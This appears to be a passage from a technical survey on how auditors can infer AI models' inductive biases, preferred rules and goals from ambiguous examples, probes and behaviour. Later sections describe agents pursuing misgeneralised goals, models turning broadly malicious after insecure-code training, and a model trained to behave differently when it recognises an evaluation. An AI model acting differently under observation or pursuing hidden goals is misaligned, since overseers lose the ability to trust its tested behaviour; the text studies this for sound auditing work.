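The fitting methods need a fixed list of answers or a formula for what each task predicts. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is more likely to sort reviews by sentiment or by topic may have neither. The auditor can instead show the model examples that fit both rules, then see which rule it follows on reviews where the two rules give different answers.

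### How to build the test

Suppose a prompt contains positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. A positive restaurant review separates the two rules, because it gets a 1 under the sentiment rule and a 0 under the topic rule. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two rules and check that the model can follow each of them when the examples leave no doubt.
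2. Fill a prompt with examples on which the rules agree, using each label equally often and a random order.
3. Test the model on cases where the rules disagree, with equal numbers of both kinds (here, positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews).
4. Repeat with the labels exchanged and with several wordings of the prompt.

The same design can compare two goals that lead to the same actions in every example.

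The first step matters because a model may ignore a rule that it can't work out. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a suitable control, which draws examples from either an ambiguous pool or a pool that identifies the rule, then asks the same test questions. On two Qwen models, the identifying examples gave higher accuracy, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. If identifying examples don't improve a model's answers in this way, its choice after ambiguous examples is weak evidence of which rule it prefers.

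The third and fourth steps guard against a misleading score of 50 per cent. The rule "1 for positive film reviews, 0 for everything else" also fits every example in the prompt. A model that follows it answers 0 to every test case, which agrees with the sentiment rule on half of them and with the topic rule on the other half, so the model appears to have no preference. A model that answers 0 regardless of the examples gets the same score. Exchanging the labels distinguishes the two, because the first model then answers 1 every time and the second still answers 0.

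The wording of a prompt can itself make a model favour one option. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared fifty prompts that asked models to choose between two items. If a prompt led models to favour the first option when the items were names, it was likely to do the same for cities. An auditor can therefore measure this bias on neutral material before running the real test.

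### From a choice rate to prior odds

If both rules explain the labels equally well, the likelihood ratio is one, and the odds after the examples equal the prior odds. If a model draws a rule from its posterior each time it answers, and it follows the sentiment rule in 75 of 100 test cases, the estimated prior odds are three to one in favour of that rule, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2:1 to 5:1.

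The two rules may not explain the labels equally well, even if both fit every example. Suppose the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 under the sentiment rule but only 0.80 under the review-length rule, because it counts words badly. Each example multiplies the odds on sentiment by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Even prior odds grow to 2.0 after four examples, 4.0 after eight and 15.6 after sixteen. An auditor who used only the sixteen-example prompt would report a strong preference that the model did not have at the start. The auditor can again recover the prior by extrapolating the log odds from several prompt lengths back to zero examples.

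The calculation also fails if the model always picks the more probable rule instead of sampling, because it would then follow the sentiment rule every time at odds of only 1.01 to one. In practice, such models often follow the sentiment rule between 50 and 100 per cent of the time, because their odds vary across test cases. Suppose the log odds average 0.5, which corresponds to prior odds of 1.65. The model picks sentiment 69 per cent of the time if the log odds have a standard deviation of 1 across cases, and 98 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 0.25. Treating these rates as sampled choices would give prior odds of 2.2 and 43, although the prior is the same. If the auditor can read the probabilities of the two labels, averaging their log odds avoids this problem.

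### The first measurements

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Each prompt contained 16 examples in random order, eight with each label. The researchers used three sets of examples for each pair of rules and averaged the results over 1,200 test cases. They also corrected for the models' general preference for some labels.

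Each test compared the usual rule for a dataset with a rival rule. For film and restaurant reviews, the usual rule was sentiment, and the rivals included topic, length, capital letters and the final punctuation mark. The table shows how often each model followed the usual rule, averaged over the rivals.

| Usual rule | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | 89% | 97% |
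| Whether a comment is toxic | 46% | 46% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 32% | 66% |
| Whether the answer to a question is yes | 38% | 73% |

Both models strongly favoured sentiment. On pairs of sentences, the base model tended to choose the rival rules over the usual ones. When the labels could show either whether the second sentence followed from the first or what genre the text was, it chose genre 88 per cent of the time. The tuned model favoured the usual rules, perhaps because its further training had included similar tasks.

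These percentages can't be turned into prior odds, because the team always took the more probable label. A slight preference that barely varies between reviews could produce the 97 per cent. The 46 per cent for toxicity could mean that the model prefers neither rule, or it could come from a third rule that fits the examples.

To test how strong the models' preferences were, the team replaced half of the examples with ones that fitted only the rival rule. In the tuned model, this raised the share of answers that followed topic instead of sentiment from 8 to 99 per cent, but the share that followed punctuation instead of sentiment rose only from 0.9 to 2.0 per cent. A Bayesian learner that expected one label in ten to be wrong would multiply the odds on punctuation by nine for each of the eight new examples, or by 43 million in total. It seems unlikely that the model's prior favoured sentiment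 by more than that. More likely, the model had trouble recognising the punctuation rule at all. Si and colleagues suggest something similar for a rule about overlapping words, which was also hard to teach.

Label words had a large effect. When the team replaced "1" and "0" with words for the genres, such as "government" and "fiction", the share of the tuned model's answers that followed genre rose from 29 to 95 per cent in one comparison. An auditor who wants to measure the prior should therefore use labels that don't hint at either rule. Naming the rule in an instruction also helped the tuned model but not the base model. The models are long out of date, so the test design is more useful than the percentages.

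### Asking the model to write the rule

An auditor can also ask a model to state the rule it sees in a set of examples. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (published at EMNLP 2025), Liu, Yu and He (2024) tested how much the examples influence the stated rule. They gave GPT-4o a description of a task, such as telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, and had it write five candidate rules, once with 30 labelled examples and once with none. GPT-4o then used each rule to classify new cases.

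| Over five tasks | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best rule | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Average accuracy of the five rules | 62.7% | 62.1% |

Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave similar results. Reversing every label in the examples usually changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on hotel reviews by about 4.5 points. In another test, the team showed GPT-4o six examples presented as positive reviews, some of them actually negative, and asked it to write a rule describing positive reviews and cite the examples that supported the rule. When five of the six were negative, GPT-4o cited about one positive example on average and avoided the negative ones.

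Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's prior mainly determines which rules it proposes. The task description probably contributes a lot to this result, because it specifies what to look for before the model sees any examples. The study therefore measures the prior for a named task, which is likely to be much narrower than the prior for an unlabelled prompt.

Different rules can also have similar accuracy. On hotel reviews, reversing the labels changed nearly half of the individual predictions. GPT-4o could also use its own knowledge to make up for a poor rule during classification, so the team removed all mention of the task from the classification prompt. The difference between the two sets of rules remained small on average. Data did help when the model revised its rules after seeing how well they scored on held-out cases. The best rule's accuracy then rose to about 70 per cent, with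 or without examples in the prompt.

### Whether models prefer simpler rules

If models generally favoured simple rules, an auditor could predict many of their choices without testing each pair of rules. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits with labels that matched both the first bit and the majority of three particular bits. On new strings where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 followed the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule.

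A learner could show this preference without favoring simplicity itself. With five bits, five rules copy a bit and ten take the majority of three. If a learner gives the two kinds of rule equal total weight, each copying rule starts with twice the weight of each majority rule. With seven bits, there are 7 copying rules and 35 majority rules, so each copying rule starts with five times the weight. The first bit also stands out because of its position, and an auditor could check for this by making the simple rule copy a later bit.

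Deora and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences from two kinds of Markov chain, in equal proportions. In one kind, each symbol depended on the previous symbol, and in the other it depended on the previous three. The second kind includes the first as a special case, yet the networks predicted from one symbol when given sequences from the simpler kind. The team explain this with an approximation for the probability that each kind of chain gives to a sequence of T symbols:

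log P(sequence | order s) ≈ best fit − (V^s × (V − 1) / 2) × log T

Here s is the number of previous symbols that matter, V is the alphabet size, and V^s × (V − 1) is the number of free probabilities in a chain. Both kinds fit a long sequence from the simpler kind about equally well, so the penalty determines which is preferred. With two symbols and a sequence of length 300, the penalties differ by 3 × log 300. That favours the simpler kind by roughly 300³, or 27 million to one, although the prior odds are equal.

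The preference therefore comes from the likelihood, not from the prior over kinds of chain. A flexible family of rules spreads its probability over many possible sequences, leaving less for each. An auditor who uses ambiguous examples to compare two families could easily mistake this effect for a prior, but comparing two specific rules avoids the effect.

Training also matters, since networks trained only on the complex kind of chain did not use the simpler statistics when given simple sequences. LSTMs needed considerably more capacity than transformers to pick the right kind of chain.

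Evidence from ease of learning supports the same conclusion. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, invented the word "bnik" and had models infer its meaning from 20 labelled examples about numbers of apples and other objects. They measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest description. "Less than 5" needs one, and "between 5 and 10" needs three. As complexity rose from one to five operators, average accuracy fell from 90 to 74 per cent for Qwen2-72B and from 83 to 66 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. But a model could fail on a complex concept either because it gives the concept little prior weight or because it makes mistakes when applying it. The study also used only one prompt template.

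Some evidence counts against a general preference for simplicity. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models facts about a tree of invented categories and asked for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. With real categories, a model might have to explain why various rats and squirrels are mammals. The single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" would explain this, but so would the two narrower hypotheses "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals".

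The study's quality score is based on how many times, on average, each hypothesis in a set helps to explain an observation. The score is the average for the model's set divided by the average for the simplest set. In one example, the simplest set has three hypotheses used nine times in total, and another set has five hypotheses used ten times in total. The second set's score is (10/5) / (9/3), or 0.67. Even the newest models in the study, GPT-5.4 and o3, gave valid explanations more often than they gave the simplest one, and the gap widened as the trees grew taller. Some answers merely repeated the observations.

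The results are easier to reconcile if one separates finding a rule from preferring it. The rule of copying a bit is easy to find, but finding the simplest explanation in a tall tree takes some searching. A model might prefer the general rule about rodents if it found that rule. To test this, an auditor could give the model both explanations and ask which is more plausible.

A test that varies the difference in complexity between two rules is more informative than one that uses a single pair. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes such a test for models that forecast numerical series. The experimenters show a model the start of a series and measure how often it prefers a simple continuation to one that is equally or more complex. When the two are equally complex, every model chooses each about half the time. When the second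 has a great deal of extra structure, every model rejects it because it visibly breaks the earlier pattern. Differences in simplicity bias appear only between these extremes.

### What counts as simple

A rule's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with operators for "and" and "exactly one of", the rules "A and B" and "exactly one of A and B" need one operator each. In a language that has only "or" and "not", the first becomes

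not (not A or not B)

which has four operators. The second becomes

not (not A or B) or not (A or not B)

which has seven. An auditor who found that a model preferred the first rule could call this a preference for simplicity in one language but not in the other.

*Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports how much description length can depend on the language used. Across the same 65,536 Boolean categories, the longest description has 8 symbols in a language with nine operators, 16 in a language with only "not both", and 35 in a language with only "or" and "not". Researchers usually cannot infer the right language from behaviour. In simulations the paper cites, they recovered a learner's true language from its learning data in well under one per cent of experiments.

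Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, does not always determine which of two short rules is simpler. Changing the programming language alters every object's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can exceed the difference between the two rules. The rules must also be encoded as strings, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note that different encodings of words such as "most" and "all" can rank their complexity differently.

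They propose instead to measure how easily neural networks learn a rule. For words like these, LSTMs and transformers gave similar rankings. They acknowledge that no ranking can hold for all learners and all possible rules, and leave open how far the agreement extends. Ease of learning also has a drawback for an audit, because saying that models prefer rules that models learn easily nearly restates the finding. It is safest to choose a measure of complexity before the test and to check whether another reasonable measure reverses the result.

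### Many small datasets instead of two rules

Sometimes the auditor has a theory of how a domain works but no particular pair of rules to compare. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe for this situation. The probe tests whether the functions a model learns from small datasets depend on the quantities that matter in the theory, called the state. In Othello, the state is the position on the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

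The probe for a game works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 sequences with their labels.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this small dataset.
3. Record its predictions for sequences outside the dataset.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 datasets in all.

There is no correct answer for a state missing from the dataset. But a model that thinks in terms of states should give the same answer to two sequences that reach the same state, and its answers for different states should often differ. Two scores measure this:

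R-IB = share of equal predictions for pairs with the same state

D-IB = 1 − share of equal predictions for pairs with different states

The team rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a model that always answers 1 would get a perfect score on the first and fail the second.

A transformer trained on Othello almost always predicted legal moves, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same architecture without training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was more likely to give equal predictions for two different positions if they allowed the same legal moves. It had apparently learned to group positions by what its training required it to predict.

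### Good orbits without Newton's laws

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planets' next positions from earlier ones. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in new orbits. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), and compared it with a reference model that received this state directly. The fine-tuned transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

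They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model that received the true state.

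A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network may have had no way to learn the planets' masses. The fine-tuning data reduced this problem by including two measured forces from every test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. Another network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better.

Transformers can learn to prefer Newtonian mechanics, so the result does not apply to all of them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) varied how much of an orbit a transformer received as context. With a long context, the transformer fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued the curve, but with a short one it computed forces from the most recent positions, as Newton's laws require. Both methods were accurate, and changing the context length was enough to change which one the transformer learned.

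The probe fine-tunes the model, so it measures a bias of further training, not strictly the prior that the model uses in context. Its scores also depend on the training setup. For the Othello transformer, increasing each dataset from 10 to 500 examples lowered R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. An auditor of in-context learning could put the small datasets in prompts instead of fine-tuning on them.

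Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of this with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from a solar system and the size of the force at 10 of them, without identifying the numbers as forces, and had it predict the rest. Most predictions were poor. None of the formulas that matched the predictions was Newton's law, although they were simpler than those from the fine-tuned network. The test used only five solar systems and one prompt wording, so it cannot show whether the models gave Newton's law a low prior, failed to recognise that it applied, or made arithmetic errors.

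## Probing for preferred goals and characters

Ambiguous examples show which rule a model follows when several would fit. We can similarly ask which outcome an agent (a system that chooses actions) pursues when its situation leaves the goal open. Goals are harder to infer than rules because an agent's actions also depend on what it expects to happen and how well it chooses.

### Meta-trained agents with a known goal

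The methods for tasks carry over well when training fixes the goal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020) trained LSTMs on 14 kinds of task for which one can calculate the best possible behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin example, and four were bandit problems with two levers and 20 pulls. An ideal player sometimes pulls the lever that looks worse, because the result may improve its later choices.

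For prediction tasks, the team gave the network and the ideal learner the same observations and added up the KL divergences between their forecasts. For bandit tasks, they compared average rewards, since several strategies can be equally good. Over 500 episodes and ten training runs, the networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents.

The team also compared internal states. They trained a small translator network to turn one agent's state into the other's, then ran the second agent from the translated state. When the ideal agent started from the network's translated states, it gave nearly the same outputs as the network. The reverse translation was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network stores more information than the task requires. The ideal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in two different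 states, and the ideal agent's state doesn't contain the information needed to choose between them.

Similar states alone are weak evidence. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a large random network keeps a distinct trace of every history. An auditor who uses this method should also compare outputs and include an untrained network as a control.

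These agents had a prior over levers, but their goal was always reward. If the goal is also unknown, a single choice can fit more than one combination of prior and goal. Suppose one lever always pays 0.55 and the other pays either 1 or nothing, with an unknown probability. A player with a uniform prior expects 0.5 from the unknown lever, so with one pull left it takes the known one. With two pulls left, it does better by trying the unknown lever first, which earns 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108 on average, against 1.10 for staying with the known lever. A player that cares only about the next pull, but expects 0.667 from the unknown lever, makes the same first choice. The auditor can tell the two apart by offering each a single final pull, since the first player would choose the known lever and the second the unknown one.

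An agent might also avoid the unknown lever because it is sensitive to risk or to its own lack of knowledge, whatever mean reward its prior assigns to that lever. Bayes-optimal agents consider only average reward, but *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports changes to meta-training that produce agents with these sensitivities.

### Goals that coincided in training

In the classic experiments of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained each agent in environments where two goals led to the same behaviour, then tested it in environments where the goals led to different behaviour.

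| Game | Training | Test | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a platform game | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Runs to the end and usually ignores the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Goes to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Goes to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
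| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects every key before opening the last chests |

The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way, so incompetence does not explain the results. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

A little evidence against the wrong goal can be enough to keep an agent from learning it. When the team placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels, agents became much better at going for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread over the last fifth of each level were enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The maze agent, however, kept heading for the corner until the cheese's possible positions covered a fairly large region. The learning method matters too. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that had trained only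 with coins at the end but came to pursue the coin after it continued learning in the test levels without any reward information.

Even agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin missed it less often than a simulated player that could not see it, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that these agents ignore the coin. An auditor needs a baseline like this because an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident.

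"Runs to the end" also fits several goals. The agent might have been heading for the wall that closes each level, so the team let it pass through the wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running right.

The agent's value estimates suggested a different goal. During training, one part of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the part that chooses actions learns from these estimates. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether or not a coin was visible made no clear difference. An auditor who had inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

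Langosco and colleagues also treat the goal as something an observer can infer by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

One method estimates the probability that a system is pursuing a goal rather than following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, one simulated player kept going to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another player had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved, and its probability of pursuing a goal was 0.07. The method becomes impractical in large environments, and a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

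The prior in this formula describes the observer's uncertainty, not a distribution inside the agent. The CoinRun agents were feedforward networks without memory, so nothing they saw earlier in a level could change what they pursued later. The experiments show the inductive bias of a training process, meaning which goals it tends to produce, rather than an agent that starts with weights on several goals and updates them.

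### Robots that return to a familiar task

Robots that take written instructions are closer to in-context learners, because the instruction is evidence about the goal. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually fine-tune these models on only a few of the tasks possible in each scene. The team's benchmark, LIBERO-CF, pairs the familiar simulated scenes with instructions for other tasks that are possible there, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. The team ran each model 50 times on each of the benchmark's 50 tasks.

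The table shows how often the models completed each task. The first two columns come from the original benchmark, LIBERO, and the last two from LIBERO-CF.

| Model | Trained task, with its instruction | Trained task, no instruction | Instructed task, new instruction | Trained task, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
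| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Fang and colleagues describe this with Bayes' rule:

P(action | image, instruction) ∝ P(action | image) × P(instruction | action, image)

The first factor is a prior over actions given the scene. On this reading, the scene favours the trained task so strongly that the instruction can't outweigh it. In one part of LIBERO, where many tasks share a single scene, the models completed only 3 to 10 per cent of tasks when given no instruction, as we would expect if the image is normally enough to identify the task.

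The no-instruction column may not measure the prior directly, because π0 completed the trained task more often with the wrong instruction than with none. Differences between the scenes in the two tests may explain part of this gap. An empty instruction could also be unfamiliar input that disrupts the model.

Low success on the instructed tasks partly reflects a lack of skill. To separate skill from preference, the team removed the trained task's object from one set of scenes and repeated the same instructions. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. So the model could do many of the tasks it had failed, but it still failed almost half the time without that object in the scene.

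Tests on a real robot arm gave similar results. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration for each of the others. The robot then took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one. In another scene, the robot was supposed to pick up a mustard bottle but took the familiar roll of tape in 3 of 10 trials. The team varied the objects' positions, so the robot had to find the tape each time, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating a memorised movement.

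Fang and colleagues then tried to strengthen the instruction's influence by computing the actions with and without it and exaggerating the difference. When a separate vision-only network supplied the actions without the instruction, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 21.7 per cent of trials, up from 13.2, and the trained task in 36.2 per cent, down from 60.9. The gain on the instructed task was only about a third of the drop on the trained task, so weakening the habit did not by itself produce the requested behaviour.

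### One behaviour, many goals

All these tests assume that the agent chooses reasonably well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how much depends on this assumption. They imagined an observer who knows an agent's policy (what it would do in every possible situation) and wants to split it into a goal and a planner that turns the goal into actions.

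Every row of this table perfectly explains the behaviour of an idealised CoinRun agent that always runs to the right and never reacts to the coin.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand end | Chooses the best action |
| Get the coin | Chooses the best action, but always assumes the coin is at the end |
| None | Runs right whatever the goal |
| Stay away from the right-hand end | Chooses the worst action |
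| Take exactly the actions it takes | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |

Testing more levels doesn't help here, because all five rows predict the same action in every level. More data would help in the coin audits, where the number of tosses is limited.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the goal and the planner. Any such pair produces the policy in one easy step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Adding a few instructions to a program for the policy gives the pair in the third or fifth row, so these odd explanations are always among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so the fourth row is about as simple as the first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length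 doesn't help either.

They also argue, without proof, that sensible explanations of people are much more complex than the odd ones, because they have to describe each human bias in detail. This part of the argument is weaker for simple agents, because "reach the right-hand end" is a short description and the main alternative that is about as simple is its mirror image.

The result matters to an auditor who wants to predict what an agent will do after something about it changes. Suppose a developer corrects the agent's assumption about where coins are. The agent in the second row would start collecting coins, and the agent in the first would carry on as before. If nothing about the agent will change, someone who knows its whole policy can already predict every action without naming a goal.

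### Assumptions that narrow the choice

One reply is to assume that the agent is roughly rational. A common version of this assumption is that the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to e^reward, so options with more reward are more likely to be chosen. If an agent with two options takes the first in nine cases out of ten, the first option's reward is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. The assumption rules out the mirror-image explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's mistakes are systematic, and under this assumption a repeated mistake looks like a preference. For example, a language model that favours the letter A would seem to value whichever option is labelled A.

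Researchers can also learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that does this by adjusting a nearly rational planner to fit an agent with systematic biases, or by training the planner on cases where the goal is known. An auditor of AI agents could practise on agents trained with known rewards. But the reward for CoinRun was also known, and the agents learned to pursue something else.

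A third kind of evidence comes from inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided they knew what each part of the procedure stood for. They could be wrong about that, as the CoinRun critic shows. It looked like a record of the agent's goal but predicted the wrong behaviour at the wall.

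People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal and a normal mistake. An auditor relies on the same kind of assumptions and should report them with the result.

### Language models as a distribution over characters

A language model's pretraining text contains many people and fictional characters with different goals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that a chat assistant is best understood as one of these characters. In their formal model, pretraining gives a language model a distribution over characters, or personas. Post-training shifts this distribution, because every training example is evidence about what the assistant is like. The result is still a distribution, which each conversation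 can shift further.

Suppose a model initially gives probability 0.99 to a careful assistant and 0.01 to a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, the careful assistant writes insecure code 2 per cent of the time and the malicious one 90 per cent. One training example of insecure code written in response to such a request multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 45, which raises its probability to 0.31. A second raises it to 0.95. If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would usually have written it, so the example would have been almost no evidence of malice.

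Marks and colleagues cite experiments that fit this pattern. Models trained to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people, but not if the training prompts asked for insecure code. In GPT-4o, an internal feature that controls this kind of broad misbehaviour is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

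Their examples also show why asking a model about its goals is unreliable. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of dangerous AI in fiction. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training gave the model this goal. The prompt had established that the character had a secret goal, so the model only had to supply a likely one.

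The account is hard to refute because an explanation of this kind can cover almost any odd behaviour. For example, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then corrected itself, which people don't usually do. Marks and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent assistant. They leave open whether the character accounts for everything an assistant does or whether the underlying model could have goals of its own.

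The problem of separating goals from planners also has a counterpart here. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes selecting a persona from carrying it out, and notes that nobody can observe the selection directly. A model that acts like a careful professional in 45 per cent of cases might select that persona 90 per cent of the time and succeed in half of those cases, or select it half the time and succeed in 90 per cent of those cases. The paper reports that a single persona prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others, which could come from either step.

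### How far a trained trait spreads

If traits belong to characters, training one trait in one area should change behaviour elsewhere by a predictable amount. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and used another model to judge how often the trait appeared in answers on other subjects, such as home repairs.

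The two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31 per cent of the time. If the medical rate were 90 per cent, the repair rate would be 56 per cent.

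For each pair of subjects, one line fitted to all five models explained at least 90 per cent of the variance in all 14 main comparisons. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, and the line explained a median of 94 per cent of the variance for flattery but only 67 per cent for unsafe answers. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a much flatter line than the others when the team trained it on extreme sports and tested it on medicine. The answer to the title's question is therefore a qualified yes, once someone has measured the line on other models.

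Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the same line, but the line's slope changed with which layers were trained. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. There was no such difference for flattery.

The shared lines fit the idea that different models have learned similar characters. The effect of choosing which layers to train is harder to explain if training works purely as evidence about the assistant, because the same examples should provide the same evidence regardless of the layers trained. A trait can apparently also become a local habit that has little effect on the rest of the character.

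### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an audit may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code takes) only when it is being evaluated. After this training, the model added type hints when the prompt said it was being evaluated or when it could infer this. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment shows that such a difference is possible but not how common it is.

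A language model's ability to recognise tests can bias every probe of its goals. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of an auditor's prompts as tests, and pursues the approved goal in 95 per cent of those cases but in only 50 per cent of the others. The auditor would measure 86 per cent, while ordinary users would see 50 per cent. Asking more questions of the same kind would make the auditor's estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

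An auditor can run each probe with and without signs that it is a test, such as invented company names or unusually neat dilemmas. If the answers differ, recognising the test affects how the model responds. Matching answers don't rule out this effect, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

### From a preferred goal to a prior over goals

An agent has a prior over goals, in the same sense as a prior over tasks, only if it starts with weight on several goals and shifts that weight as evidence comes in. By this standard, some existing probes support stronger claims than others.

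| Probe | Strongest claim it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit agents compared with ideal ones | The agent updates a prior over its environment | Training fixed the goal |
| CoinRun and the mazes | Training tends to produce one goal rather than another | The agents could not update their goals |
| LIBERO-CF | A familiar scene often outweighs a new instruction | The test did not vary the strength of the instruction |
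| Spread of trained traits | A trait's spread to other subjects is partly predictable | The evidence changed the weights and was not in the prompt |
| Asking for a secret goal | Some goals are likely for a character like this | Any link to what the model does |

The design with ambiguous examples could fill some of these gaps. An auditor could show a language model records of an assistant booking trains that were both the cheapest and the fastest available, then have it choose between a cheap train and a fast one. Suppose it picks the cheap train 80 per cent of the time. The auditor then adds records in which the assistant paid more for a faster train. If one such record lowers the share to 50 per cent and a second lowers it to 20, the odds of choosing the cheap train have fallen from 4:1 to 1:1 and then to 1:4. Each record divides the odds by four, as Bayes' rule would predict, and the model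 started at 4:1 in favour of saving money.

If the share stayed at 80 per cent after twenty such records, the model would have a fixed habit or would be failing to read the travel times. Offering trains that differ only in speed would help tell which. Interpreting even a perfect result would require an assumption about how the model chooses, since a model that found prices easier to compare than travel times could start with the same four-to-one odds.

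## Predicting how a model handles unusual instructions

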